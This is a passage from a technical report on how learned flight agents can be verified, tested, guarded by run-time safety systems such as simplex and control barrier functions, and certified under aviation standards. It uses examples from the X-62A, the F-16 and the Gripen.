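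Tracking the range of each quantity takes the least computation. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The upper bound of 2 comes from letting both units reach 1 at once, which is impossible because one needs x₁ to be larger and the other needs x₂ to be larger.

Splitting the problem into cases gives a tighter bound:

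1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0, so f = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with k of them has up to 2ᵏ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases can't occur, but a program has to rule them out. The program can instead split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the example gives four smaller squares, and the fast method proves a maximum of 1 on each of them. One round of halving gives 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 values of a small colour image. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

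Better bounds can reduce the amount of splitting. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the program gets the exact maximum without splitting anything. Linear bounds of this kind are rarely exact, so the leading tools combine them with splitting.

### Solvers, reachable sets and maps of unsafe regions

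A solver turns the network and the unsafe outputs into constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them. Any such input is a concrete counterexample to the property, which makes solvers useful for debugging. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Reachability analysis works forwards from the inputs, as in the worked example, to compute a set certain to contain every output the network could produce from X. If that set contains no unsafe output, the property holds. If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the bounds may be too loose, so the tool splits X and repeats the analysis on each part. Marzari and colleagues find that tools based on linear bounds work best for checking many properties of the same policy.

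Engineers may also want to know where a policy goes wrong, so that they can retrain it there or keep the aircraft away. Enumeration tries to map every input in X that leads to an unsafe output. This is harder still, because it has to find all the violations rather than one. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with two approximate ones, PREMAP and RF-ProVe:

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
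| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 100% of the unsafe region in 6,352 seconds | 90.8% in 13 seconds | 90.5% in 0.3 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | No result given | 75.5% in 32 seconds | 76.8% in 4.5 seconds |
| Lunar lander game | No result given | 75.1% in 85 seconds | 75.6% in 59 seconds |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | No result given | 78.7% in 656 seconds | 90.1% in 66 seconds |

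PREMAP made no errors in the regions it mapped, while RF-ProVe, which relies partly on sampling, had an error of up to 0.3%. A map that misses a quarter of the unsafe region can still guide retraining, but it can't show that the unmapped area is safe. These tasks are all small compared with air combat.

### Collision-avoidance networks

The field's best-known test case also comes from Katz and colleagues' 2017 work. It uses ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The advice came from a very large lookup table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. The networks are therefore learned policies, although they were not trained by trial and error. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One of the ten properties is that a network must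 not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. So in eight years, proof became routine for networks of this size. The counterexamples are also useful, because each is a specific encounter that an engineer can inspect.

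Results on other networks were more mixed. These are the figures for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
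| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 100% of 18 queries |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was among those the tool handled completely, partly because some of the queries for it changed only a single pixel. The small transformers were harder, even though their designers had made them unusually shallow to make them easier to verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the queries for the transformers and for the classifiers with 100 and 200 categories. The team left out queries that a simple method could already prove, so these percentages understate what the tools can do.

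A proof is also reliable only if the program that produced it is. One benchmark contained 50 queries with counterexamples that were deliberately hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of these false properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a careful buyer would run several tools and test the policy on the computer that will run it in flight.

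### From one decision to a whole flight

A policy can pass every check on its individual decisions and still be unsafe. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate over many steps until the agent reaches a dangerous state. The uncertainty in a proof also grows with each step. If the bounds on an aircraft's position widen by 5% per step, they are about 130 times as wide after 100 steps, or two seconds at the AlphaDogfight Trials' rate of 50 steps per second.

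A proof about a whole flight also needs a model of the world. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one part of a tool bounds the network's commands and another uses equations of motion to bound where those commands could take the machine. The process then repeats from those possible positions. If the equations are wrong, as in the landing simulator that understated the risk of a crash, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion.

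The model has to include people too. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for this kind of proof. In one problem, an aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and a set of networks advises the pilot when to climb or descend. The vertical distance between the two aircraft must be more than 100 feet at each second for the next ten seconds.

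| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot responds moderately | Pilot responds as badly as the rules allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the networks are safe depends on how the pilot in the model behaves, so analyzing the networks alone cannot show whether they are safe.

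CORA's other results in the competition were mixed. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone would settle close to its target altitude within five seconds of flight. For a pole on a cart, it succeeded only after the engineers cut the range of each of four starting conditions to 40%, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states. It could not prove that a spacecraft trained by RL to dock would stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but the bounds grew too wide to be useful. This failure doesn't show that the spacecraft is unsafe.

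Training can make a policy easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained with ordinary RL, but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. This is one of the more promising results in the field because developers could choose such training from the start, but the task was only six seconds of steering around one obstacle, which is far simpler than air combat.

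The hardest part of proving a policy safe may be stating what to prove. "Fly well" is harder to write as a formula than "stay above 1,000 feet". A landing agent that climbs forever satisfies "never crash", so the formula must also require it to land, set a deadline, and limit how hard it touches down. For an agent that sees through a camera, even "don't land if there is a truck on the runway" is hard to formalize, because nobody has a formula that picks out every image with a truck in it.

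Researchers partly solved this problem for the taxiing network in the 2025 competition by attaching the controller to a second network, which generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the scene. A tool can then check the controller on every image the second network can produce, but real cameras will also produce images outside that set.

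Marzari and colleagues also note that existing tools work poorly on policies with memory, teams of agents and transformers, and that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing proofs over many steps. An air combat agent that has to work with other aircraft and remember where it last saw an enemy would be hard for these tools to verify. Proof is therefore most useful today for small components with clear rules, such as the network that issues a collision warning.

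### Counting flights without a failure

Testing doesn't require a formula for the network or the world, but how much it can show depends on the number of tests. Ellis and colleagues suggest that methods that examine only inputs and outputs are often better for whole systems, while methods that examine the internals suit individual components.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an agent gets through n trials without failing, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

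(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To show that the landing agent crashes at most once in 100,000 approaches, testers would need about 300,000 approaches without a crash. The same rule applies to hours of flight. A common target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without such a failure, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

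Small test records therefore support much weaker claims than they seem to. Heron's five wins out of five against a human pilot show only that, at the same confidence, its win rate is above about 55%, because an agent that won 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty. If none of the X-62A's 21 early test flights had a rule breach, they show only that the breach rate is below about 13% per flight.

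Even these figures assume that the trials are independent tests of the same agent and that they represent real use. Neither record fits the first assumption well, because the human pilot was adapting to Heron's agent by the fifth fight and the X-62A's engineers changed its agents almost daily. The second assumption matters because even 300,000 safe approaches in calm weather wouldn't show how an agent handles gusts. The problem is worse against an enemy, who can choose conditions that the trials didn't cover. KataGo would have won nearly all of any number of ordinary games against human amateurs, and still lost to someone who knew about its weakness involving rings.

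Saab's new computing facility makes it feasible to simulate billions of flight hours, but completing them without a failure would show only that the agent rarely fails in the simulator.

### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose severe gusts occur on one approach in 10,000 and the landing agent crashes in a tenth of those, or once in 100,000 approaches overall. Testers who sampled approaches at random would need about ten million to see 100 crashes, but if they simulated only gusty approaches, they would need about 1,000. They could then estimate the overall crash rate to within about a fifth by multiplying the crash rate in gusts by the frequency of gusts.

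This is importance sampling, the method behind the sepsis estimates, but here testers use it to choose tests rather than to reweight old records. It works only if they have thought of gusts and know how often gusts occur. Testers can also train a program to search for conditions that make the agent fail, as researchers did with KataGo. That finds failures nobody predicted but doesn't show how often they would happen in use.

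Hazard analysis is a more systematic way to decide what to look for. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt a method that safety engineers use for conventional control systems. It proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They divide the mission into phases, because they can't divide the network into parts with separate jobs.
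3. For each phase, they ask how an action could be dangerous: if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon.
4. They disturb the simulation with wind, sensor noise and delays to find out which of these errors occur.
5. They restrict where the agent may operate, or retrain it, and repeat the analysis.

Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to fly through a forest. It avoided a tree in all 20 trials in still air, but the success rate fell as the wind rose:

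| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Someone who had tested the drone only in still air could have used the zero-failure rule to put its failure rate below 14%, but the rate was 45% in a wind of 9 metres per second. The analysis also traced most of the failures to the drone steering too little or too much.

The team then added wind to the training, and Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* that the success rate rose from 55% to 95%. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, even if each figure comes from only 20 trials. This is a good result for finding and fixing a known problem but, as with the repairs to KataGo, it doesn't show how the agent would cope with a disturbance the engineers hadn't added.

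Senczyszyn and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the original drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. One failure in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. In still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than its 0.25-metre limit. They do acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every hazard. Restricting the drone to light winds would still be sensible, as long as something enforced the restriction, such as a run-time guard (a separate system that can override the agent).

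Another approach puts a statistical bound on the behaviour of the policy and a boundary around the states where it is safe. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, build on a theorem about sampled runs. "Approximately" means that the policy breaks its safety rule with a probability below ε, and "probably" means that this statement is wrong with a probability of at most δ. Suppose that k of N runs break the rule and that the boundary has d adjustable parameters. The bound holds if

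C(k + d − 1, k) × Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, for i = 0 to k + d − 1

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which is the zero-failure rule again. For 1,000 clean runs and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.7%. With ten parameters, it rises to a little over 2%, which is the price of fitting the boundary to the same runs that provide the evidence.

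The method fits one strict boundary and one lenient one, then gives the agent more training in situations that lie between them. On a pole-balancing task, this lowered the estimated violation rate from 21–48% to 10–15%, while additional ordinary training left it at 21–43%. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method reached 9–18%. The targeted training helped, but a policy that breaks its safety rule in about one run in ten is far from ready for high-stakes use.

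The method also assumes that runs in training represent runs in deployment, which Prashant and Easwaran call a "trivial assumption". For a real aircraft it is probably the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy, because the sim-to-real gap and a hostile opponent both make deployment differ from training.

### Nobody proves that human pilots are safe

Supporters of early deployment can reply that no air force proves its pilots safe or watches each of them fly for three billion hours. This argument has some merit, since it would be odd to require a proof of safety for an agent when none was required for the pilot it replaces.

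Comparing agents with pilots also makes the target more realistic. If human crews lost one aircraft per 100,000 hours, an agent would need about 300,000 hours without a loss to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, could fly those hours in ten years. The billion-hour target suits passenger airliners better than uncrewed aircraft over a test range.

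But instructors know people better than they know agents, which is the weak point in Javorsek's comparison with trainee pilots, and this background knowledge greatly affects what a short test can show. Suppose that 99% of trainees who reach a final test are safe, and that an unsafe one would pass it half the time. A trainee who passes is then 99.5% likely to be safe. If an instructor thinks a new kind of agent has a 50% chance of being safe, passing the same test raises that chance only to 67%. An air force could build up similar knowledge about agents, but only by following many of them from their tests into use and recording which tests predicted later failures.

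Agents have one statistical advantage over human pilots, because every hour flown by any aircraft in a fleet adds to the record of the policy they share, whereas a pilot's record is mainly evidence about that pilot. Frequent retraining removes much of this advantage. If developers replaced the policy every week, as Helsing did with Centaur during its development, collecting 300,000 hours on one version would take nearly 1,800 aircraft flying nonstop. Evidence from earlier versions would still be relevant, but nobody has a reliable way to work out how much weight to give it.

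## Can a safety system around the agent replace proof about the agent?

Retraining an agent makes much of its test record out of date, but this matters less if a separate system keeps the aircraft safe. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

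*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time guards, which step in before the aircraft crosses a set limit. The guard did not require proof that the student would stay conscious. It could also monitor a learned policy, because it uses only the aircraft's state and the commands, regardless of how the pilot or agent chose them.

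### Switching to a fallback

The oldest general design is the simplex architecture, which pairs an unproved main controller with a simple backup. At each time step:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the agent's command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.

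Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, but not the agent. Airliners already use a version of this. The Boeing 777 has a complex controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, according to *Certified Control* (2021).

The third step is the hardest, because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't stop in time. The guard therefore has to act while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

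For a minimum altitude, that point is easy to calculate. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 m/s, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and the backup is a 5 g pull-up like the one Auto GCAS uses on the F-16. Gravity cancels about 1 g of this, which leaves about 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², to bend the path upwards. At constant speed the aircraft follows an arc of radius

r = v²/a = 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 m

and before it levels out it loses

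r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

The aircraft is also descending at 100 m/s, so it loses another 100 m for each second spent detecting the problem, rolling level and building up the pull. If these steps take one second in total, the guard must act at least 237 m above the floor. At 400 m/s, the pull-up alone would use about 550 m.

A guard that acts much earlier interferes with the pilot. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In this dive, 1.5 seconds is 150 m of height, so the recovery should start between 237 and 387 m above the floor.

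It is hard to work out every recoverable state of a complicated aircraft in advance, so Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates the recovery during flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take this further by removing the need to prove the backup controller safe. Their system checks each new backup plan before relying on it, and if one fails, the aircraft can follow the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the system prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

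### Ruling out actions in advance

Shielding uses a model of the task to work out which actions are safe in each state, and blocks the rest. Engineers can apply a shield during training as well as in use. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, describe the usual construction:

1. Engineers write down what must never happen, such as a crash.
2. They model the task as a game between the agent and an opponent, and mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
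3. A program also marks a state as lost if the opponent moves next and has at least one move to a lost state, or if the agent moves next and all its actions lead to lost states.
4. The program repeats this until it finds no more lost states.
5. In every remaining state, the shield permits only the actions that avoid lost states.

In the landing example, the shield treats random outcomes as if an opponent chose them. When the agent is off to one side, the shield blocks descending because it could lead to a crash, and allows only climbing. The agent therefore has to follow the cautious policy, whatever reward or discount its designer chose.

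But this kind of shield blocks any action with any chance of disaster. If even a lined-up landing had a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, the shield would never let the aircraft land. A useful shield has to tolerate some risk, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such shield can always keep the total risk within its limit without sometimes blocking a policy that was already safe enough.

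An example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent may crash on at most 1% of flights, and the weather sends half of all flights to each of two airports. Each airport has a long, safe approach and a short one with a 2% risk of crashing. An agent that takes the short approach at only one airport crashes on 1% of flights, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it at both crashes on 2%. The shield observes one flight to one airport, which isn't enough to distinguish the two agents. Allowing the short approach at both airports lets the second agent exceed the limit, while blocking it at either airport interferes with an agent that takes it only there and is within the limit.

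A common compromise is to block any action much riskier than the safest one available. This doesn't guarantee a limit on total risk, because small risks can add up. Heck and colleagues instead build shields from records of past decisions, and permit more actions as long as the total risk stays within a set limit. These shields guarantee that limit and block much less than the alternatives, but they can need large sets of records.

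Shields also help during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Two agents with shields scored well early and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable score but kept breaking the rule throughout training. This is a toy task, but it is another case where the score did not reveal unsafe behaviour.

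Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) found in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that a fixed shield can limit an agent's performance. Their method updates the shield as the agent learns and proves each new version safe under a worst-case model of the task. The resulting policies outperformed those trained with fixed shields.

### Slowing down near the limit

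Simplex leaves the agent in full control until the backup takes over. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the edge and grows with h. The aircraft can approach the edge quickly from far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it is there. If the aircraft's motion is f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state and u the command, the condition becomes

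∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h) ≥ 0

This constraint is linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the acceptable command closest to the one the agent chose. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping.

For the diving aircraft, h can be the height above the floor minus the height that a full pull-up would use:

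h = (H − H_min) − (v²/a)(1 − cos θ)

Here H is the altitude, H_min the floor and θ the dive angle. With α(h) = kh and constant speed, the condition simplifies to a minimum pull-up, n, after gravity:

n ≥ a × (1 − kh / (v sin θ))

If k is 0.5 per second, the filter requires the following in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s:

| Height above the floor | h | Minimum pull-up after gravity |
| --- | --- | --- |
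| 337 m | 200 m | None |
| 237 m | 100 m | 2 g |
| 137 m | 0 | 4 g |

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If damage limited the aircraft's acceleration to 2 g after subtracting gravity, the filter would require 2.7 g at 200 m above the floor. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides ways to find such conflicts in advance, but only for linear models, which describe real aircraft only approximately.

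Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024 they tested a filter on the X-62A, with a human pilot in place of an agent. The filter mixed the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ rose from almost 0 far from a limit to 1 at the limit. The pilot tried to break limits on g, altitude and position in 14 tests over five flights. The jet stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet, and never crossed the boundary of its permitted area.

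The jet exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down. It also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which none of the limits covered.

A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, so the results are encouraging for learned agents too. But with 14 tests and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%. The floor was also far above the ground, so a small error would have done no harm.

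### Guards on the X-62A, the F-16 and the Gripen

When learned agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights, an older system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they upgraded the jet for AI in 2022.

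Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots". Yet every test was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. This helps explain how the team could safely reprogram its agents almost daily. The rating covered the agent, trips and safety pilots together, so it doesn't show that the agents would have been safe alone.

The converted F-16s in the VENOM programme and Saab's Gripen E rely more on keeping the agent's software separate from the aircraft's own. VENOM's kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so the protections in that software should still work. In Nilsson's slides on the Gripen, the agent sits in an application layer, alongside programs for navigation and radar. Centaur could fly outside military test ranges because it was kept separate from flight control, according to European Security & Defence's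 *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025).

| Aircraft | Protection around the agent | Who takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A | Safety trips on more than 200 limits | Safety pilot, after the aircraft stabilises |
| VENOM F-16 | Separate kit; core software unchanged | Pilot, with a switch |
| Gripen E | Agent's software separate from flight control | Safety pilot |

Separation stops a fault in the agent's software from spreading to the programs that keep the aircraft flying. It does not stop a valid but dangerous command, such as a smooth turn towards a mountain. The aircraft still needs a guard or an attentive pilot to catch such commands.

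### How much proof a guard saves

Suppose an agent without a guard would hit the ground once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to prevent 2% of those crashes. (Hobbs and colleagues cite 98% reliability for Auto GCAS.) With the guard, the agent would crash once in 50,000 hours. To show this by flying them together, testers would need about 150,000 hours without a crash. Testing them separately would take about 3,000 hours without the agent making such an error, and about 150 deliberate dives without the guard failing.

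After each retraining, testers would have to repeat the 3,000 hours but not the dives. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, could log those hours in about five weeks. That is still too slow for weekly updates but far more practical than flying 150,000 hours.

The calculation assumes that the guard handles the agent's real errors as well as it handled the test dives. If the agent makes most of its errors in violent turbulence, where the guard's model is also least accurate, the combined risk is higher than calculated. The agent itself also has to be fairly reliable. One crash in 50,000 hours is still twice the loss rate of a human crew that loses one aircraft in 100,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

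Guards can therefore replace much of the missing proof that the agent won't hit the ground, leave a permitted area or overstress the aircraft. Supporters of early deployment are right that this makes supervised flights with unproved agents reasonable.

### Bad tactics and wrong targets

A safety system can enforce only rules that engineers can state and sensors can check. Some combat rules meet both conditions. During the X-62A programme, DARPA tested whether agents respected weapons engagement zones and kept a clear line of fire, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. But no simple monitor can tell whether a truck is carrying shells or flour, or whether turning left now will lose the fight in a minute. A monitor that could judge these things would probably be another learned system, and proving it safe would raise the same problems.

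Hsain and Almuhammadi show that a safety guarantee can be a poor guide to how well an agent does the rest of its job. They analysed five versions of a network-defence task and proved that a defender could always keep to its safety rule in each. They then trained attackers and defenders against each other with the shield in place. Two versions had almost identical results in the safety analysis, but an average of 22.7% of the computers stayed clean in one and 80.7% in the other.

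*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the simplex idea from control to perception. It notes that copies of one learned component can all fail in the same way, so a backup should use different algorithms or sensors. Lockheed Martin has used monitors on the X-62A to compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such a monitor could warn that an agent is outside the conditions it trained for, but it would miss a bad tactic that the agent also used in simulation.

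### When the guard is wrong

A guard's model can contain the same mistake as the agent's simulator. If a shield tolerated a 15% risk on a single descent, and its model put the risk of descending from off to one side at 10%, it would allow the landing agent to do so even if the true risk were 30%. Building the guard's model separately, from real flight data, would make a shared error less likely.

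Bad sensor data can make a guard dangerous. Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation unit were faulty. It therefore monitors the systems it depends on and won't start a recovery if one has failed. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but a learned agent that uses the same sensors could lose its guard just when its sensor data is wrong.

A safety system can also intervene when it doesn't need to. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. A learned agent wouldn't switch it off, but each false alarm would interrupt its mission, and an enemy might learn to cause them. An opponent willing to fly below the agent's minimum altitude could always escape by doing so. Auto GCAS has a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, and commanders may want something similar for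 agents in combat.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

### No pilot to take over

When the safety system on the X-62A trips, it only has to steady the aircraft until a person takes control. An uncrewed aircraft needs a fallback that can keep it safe without human help, particularly if jamming has cut its link to an operator. For fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe place. That works over a test range, but in a battle a circling aircraft is an easy target. Flying home under pre-written rules would often be better, though the route may cross enemy defences.

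Some tasks have no safe fallback. In intensive care, a safety system could cap the dose of a blood-pressure drug, but stopping the drug may kill a patient in septic shock.

An air force can accept losing some uncrewed aircraft, so the safety system's most important job may be to keep a failing aircraft away from people on the ground.

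## Can certification rules and military policy accept learned agents?

Even if a guard stops an unproved agent from flying an aircraft into the ground, an authority still has to decide whether the aircraft may enter routine use. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems, whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The War Zone quotes him as explaining that "understandability and verification are holding us back."

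Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) note in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* that, as of November 2026, no published aviation standard set out how to assure AI of any kind. Civil regulators have since published drafts, one of which covers RL, but none is in force. Armed forces can approve their own aircraft, which is how learned agents came to fly the X-62A and the Gripen.

### How conventional software gets approved

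Most certified airborne software follows DO-178C, the current version of what The Air Current calls the core document for assuring the safety of such software. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed, and the answer sets its development assurance level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
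| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage target |
| E | None | The standard sets no objectives |

At levels A to C, the work then runs as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements and break them down until each is detailed enough to program.
2. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement.
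3. They write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code.
4. They measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran.

Suppose the landing aircraft has to climb if it is more than ten metres off the centreline or if there is a vehicle on the runway. Three tests satisfy level A for this rule: one where neither condition holds, one where only the first holds, and one where only the second holds. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, so ten conditions need about 11 tests instead of the 1,024 that would cover every combination.

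Suppose a programmer has left in an old instruction to descend whenever fuel is low. No requirement mentions it, so no test triggers it, and the coverage report shows that the instruction never ran. Coverage is good at exposing behaviour that the requirements don't call for, although it doesn't prove that software is safe.

DO-178C doesn't assign software a failure rate. Test flights can't show that a flight control program meets the one-in-a-billion failure target, so regulators rely on a disciplined development process instead. If a learned policy can't go through that process, testing can't replace the process.

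### Where a network breaks the chain

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain the problem from the point of view of companies that want approval. A network's intended behaviour comes from training instead of written requirements, and people can't interpret the weights well enough to link them to a requirement.

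The program that runs a neural network is short and ordinary, and an engineer can trace "multiply these numbers and add the results" to a few lines of its code. But in a small collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights, nobody can identify which weights make it advise a left turn.

Coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% because every input passes through the whole network. In that collision-avoidance network, one test would run all the code but try only one of the possible combinations of units switched on and off. If training had produced something like the leftover fuel instruction, it would be somewhere in the weights, and the report would still show 100% coverage.

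Regulators' main substitute is learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny from the code to the data and training. Developers must show that their data are accurate and represent real use, test the model on separate data, and bound how much worse it could perform in new situations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that statistical tests alone can't meet the objectives in guidance from EASA, the European regulator.

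This substitute works best for supervised learning, where a person has labelled each example with the right answer, so the labels partly serve as requirements. An RL agent has no such labels. It creates its own training data by acting, and the reward measures how well it did without showing what it should have done. An auditor would have to examine the simulator, the reward, the discount factor and the training opponents, because a poor choice of any of these can produce an unsafe policy.

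Researchers have started to adapt safety arguments to RL. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning, and demonstrates the extension on a small wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. Developers can use the extended method to work out what kinds of evidence to assemble, but a fighter aircraft would need far more evidence than a small vehicle does.

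### The unfinished industry standard

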